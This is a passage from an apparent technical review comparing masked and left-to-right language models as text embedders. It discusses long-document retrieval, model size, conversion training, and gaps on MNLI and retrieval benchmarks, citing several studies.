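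For embeddings, the missing context matters less than the 2019 argument implies, because the last token's vector can draw on the entire text even in an ordinary left-to-right model. But that vector has to rely on the vectors of earlier tokens, which are computed without the text that follows them. This should matter more in long texts, where an early passage may only become clear much later.

Results on long documents fit this. *Diffusion vs. Autoregressive Language Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares embeddings from a diffusion language model, which attends in both directions, with embeddings from a left-to-right model. The diffusion model's embeddings performed 20% better on long-document retrieval, 8% better on retrieval that requires reasoning and 2% better on retrieval that follows instructions. On traditional embedding benchmarks, the two performed about equally well.

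Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also found that the masked model's advantage was concentrated in long documents. At 610 million parameters, it led by 7.1 points on a long-document test but by less than 2 points on each of two shorter-text tests. All their models had two-directional attention when tested, so the left-to-right model could attend to the whole document but evidently had not learned to use it well. After 22,000 steps of masked training, the left-to-right model scored 63.7 on the long documents, compared with 61.3 for the model that had used masking throughout.

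Touchent and de la Clergerie found evidence for the same conclusion with their detour models. They inserted a made-up medical fact into documents of up to 8,192 tokens and trained a probe to detect it from a single summary vector. The probe was right in 62.2% of cases for the detour model and 51.6% for the purely masked one. Next-token training therefore does no lasting harm to how well a model handles long texts, provided that the model is later trained with context from both sides.

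### Size and later training

Masked models do better at equal size in most of these comparisons, but converted left-to-right models have taken the top places on embedding benchmarks. In 2025, Weller and colleagues noted that these models led MTEB because the top models there had at least 7 billion parameters and nobody had trained masked models of that size. In early 2026, *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* presented converted models as top performers in visual document retrieval.

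Weller and colleagues expect that a masked model with 3 billion parameters would beat these larger models. Their MNLI results support this, since the masked model with 400 million parameters scored 91.3 and the converted model with 1 billion scored 89.0. Their retrieval results do not, since the converted model led by 43.2 to 42.2. It was two and a half times as large as the masked model, which is about the ratio of 7 billion to 3 billion. Retrieval is also closer than MNLI to what embedding benchmarks test.

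A fairly modest increase in size can therefore make up for the retrieval gap. Going from 400 million to 1 billion parameters raised the left-to-right model's retrieval score by 1.8 points, slightly more than the 1.7 points by which it trailed the masked model at 1 billion. Leading embedding models are also trained extensively on pairs of related texts, which teaches them to place such texts close together. The matched comparisons include only a limited amount of this training, so we can't tell from them how much it contributes to a model's leaderboard position.

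Converting left-to-right models with about 2% more training removes most of the retrieval gap at equal size, and their remaining weakness is greatest in long documents. The retrieval gap therefore most likely comes from a lack of training with right-hand context. The MNLI gap of 2 to 4 points remains after conversion and seems to depend on the objective used for most of the training. In name finding, there is hardly any gap.

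It is still unclear how much of the MNLI gap comes from the masked objective and how much from two-directional attention, because the models in every matched pair differ in both. Adding a third model to each pair, such as the one-directional masked model of Artetxe and colleagues, would separate the two effects. The gap would be due to the objective if this model matched the ordinary masked model on MNLI, and to two-directional attention if it dropped to the level of the left-to-right model.
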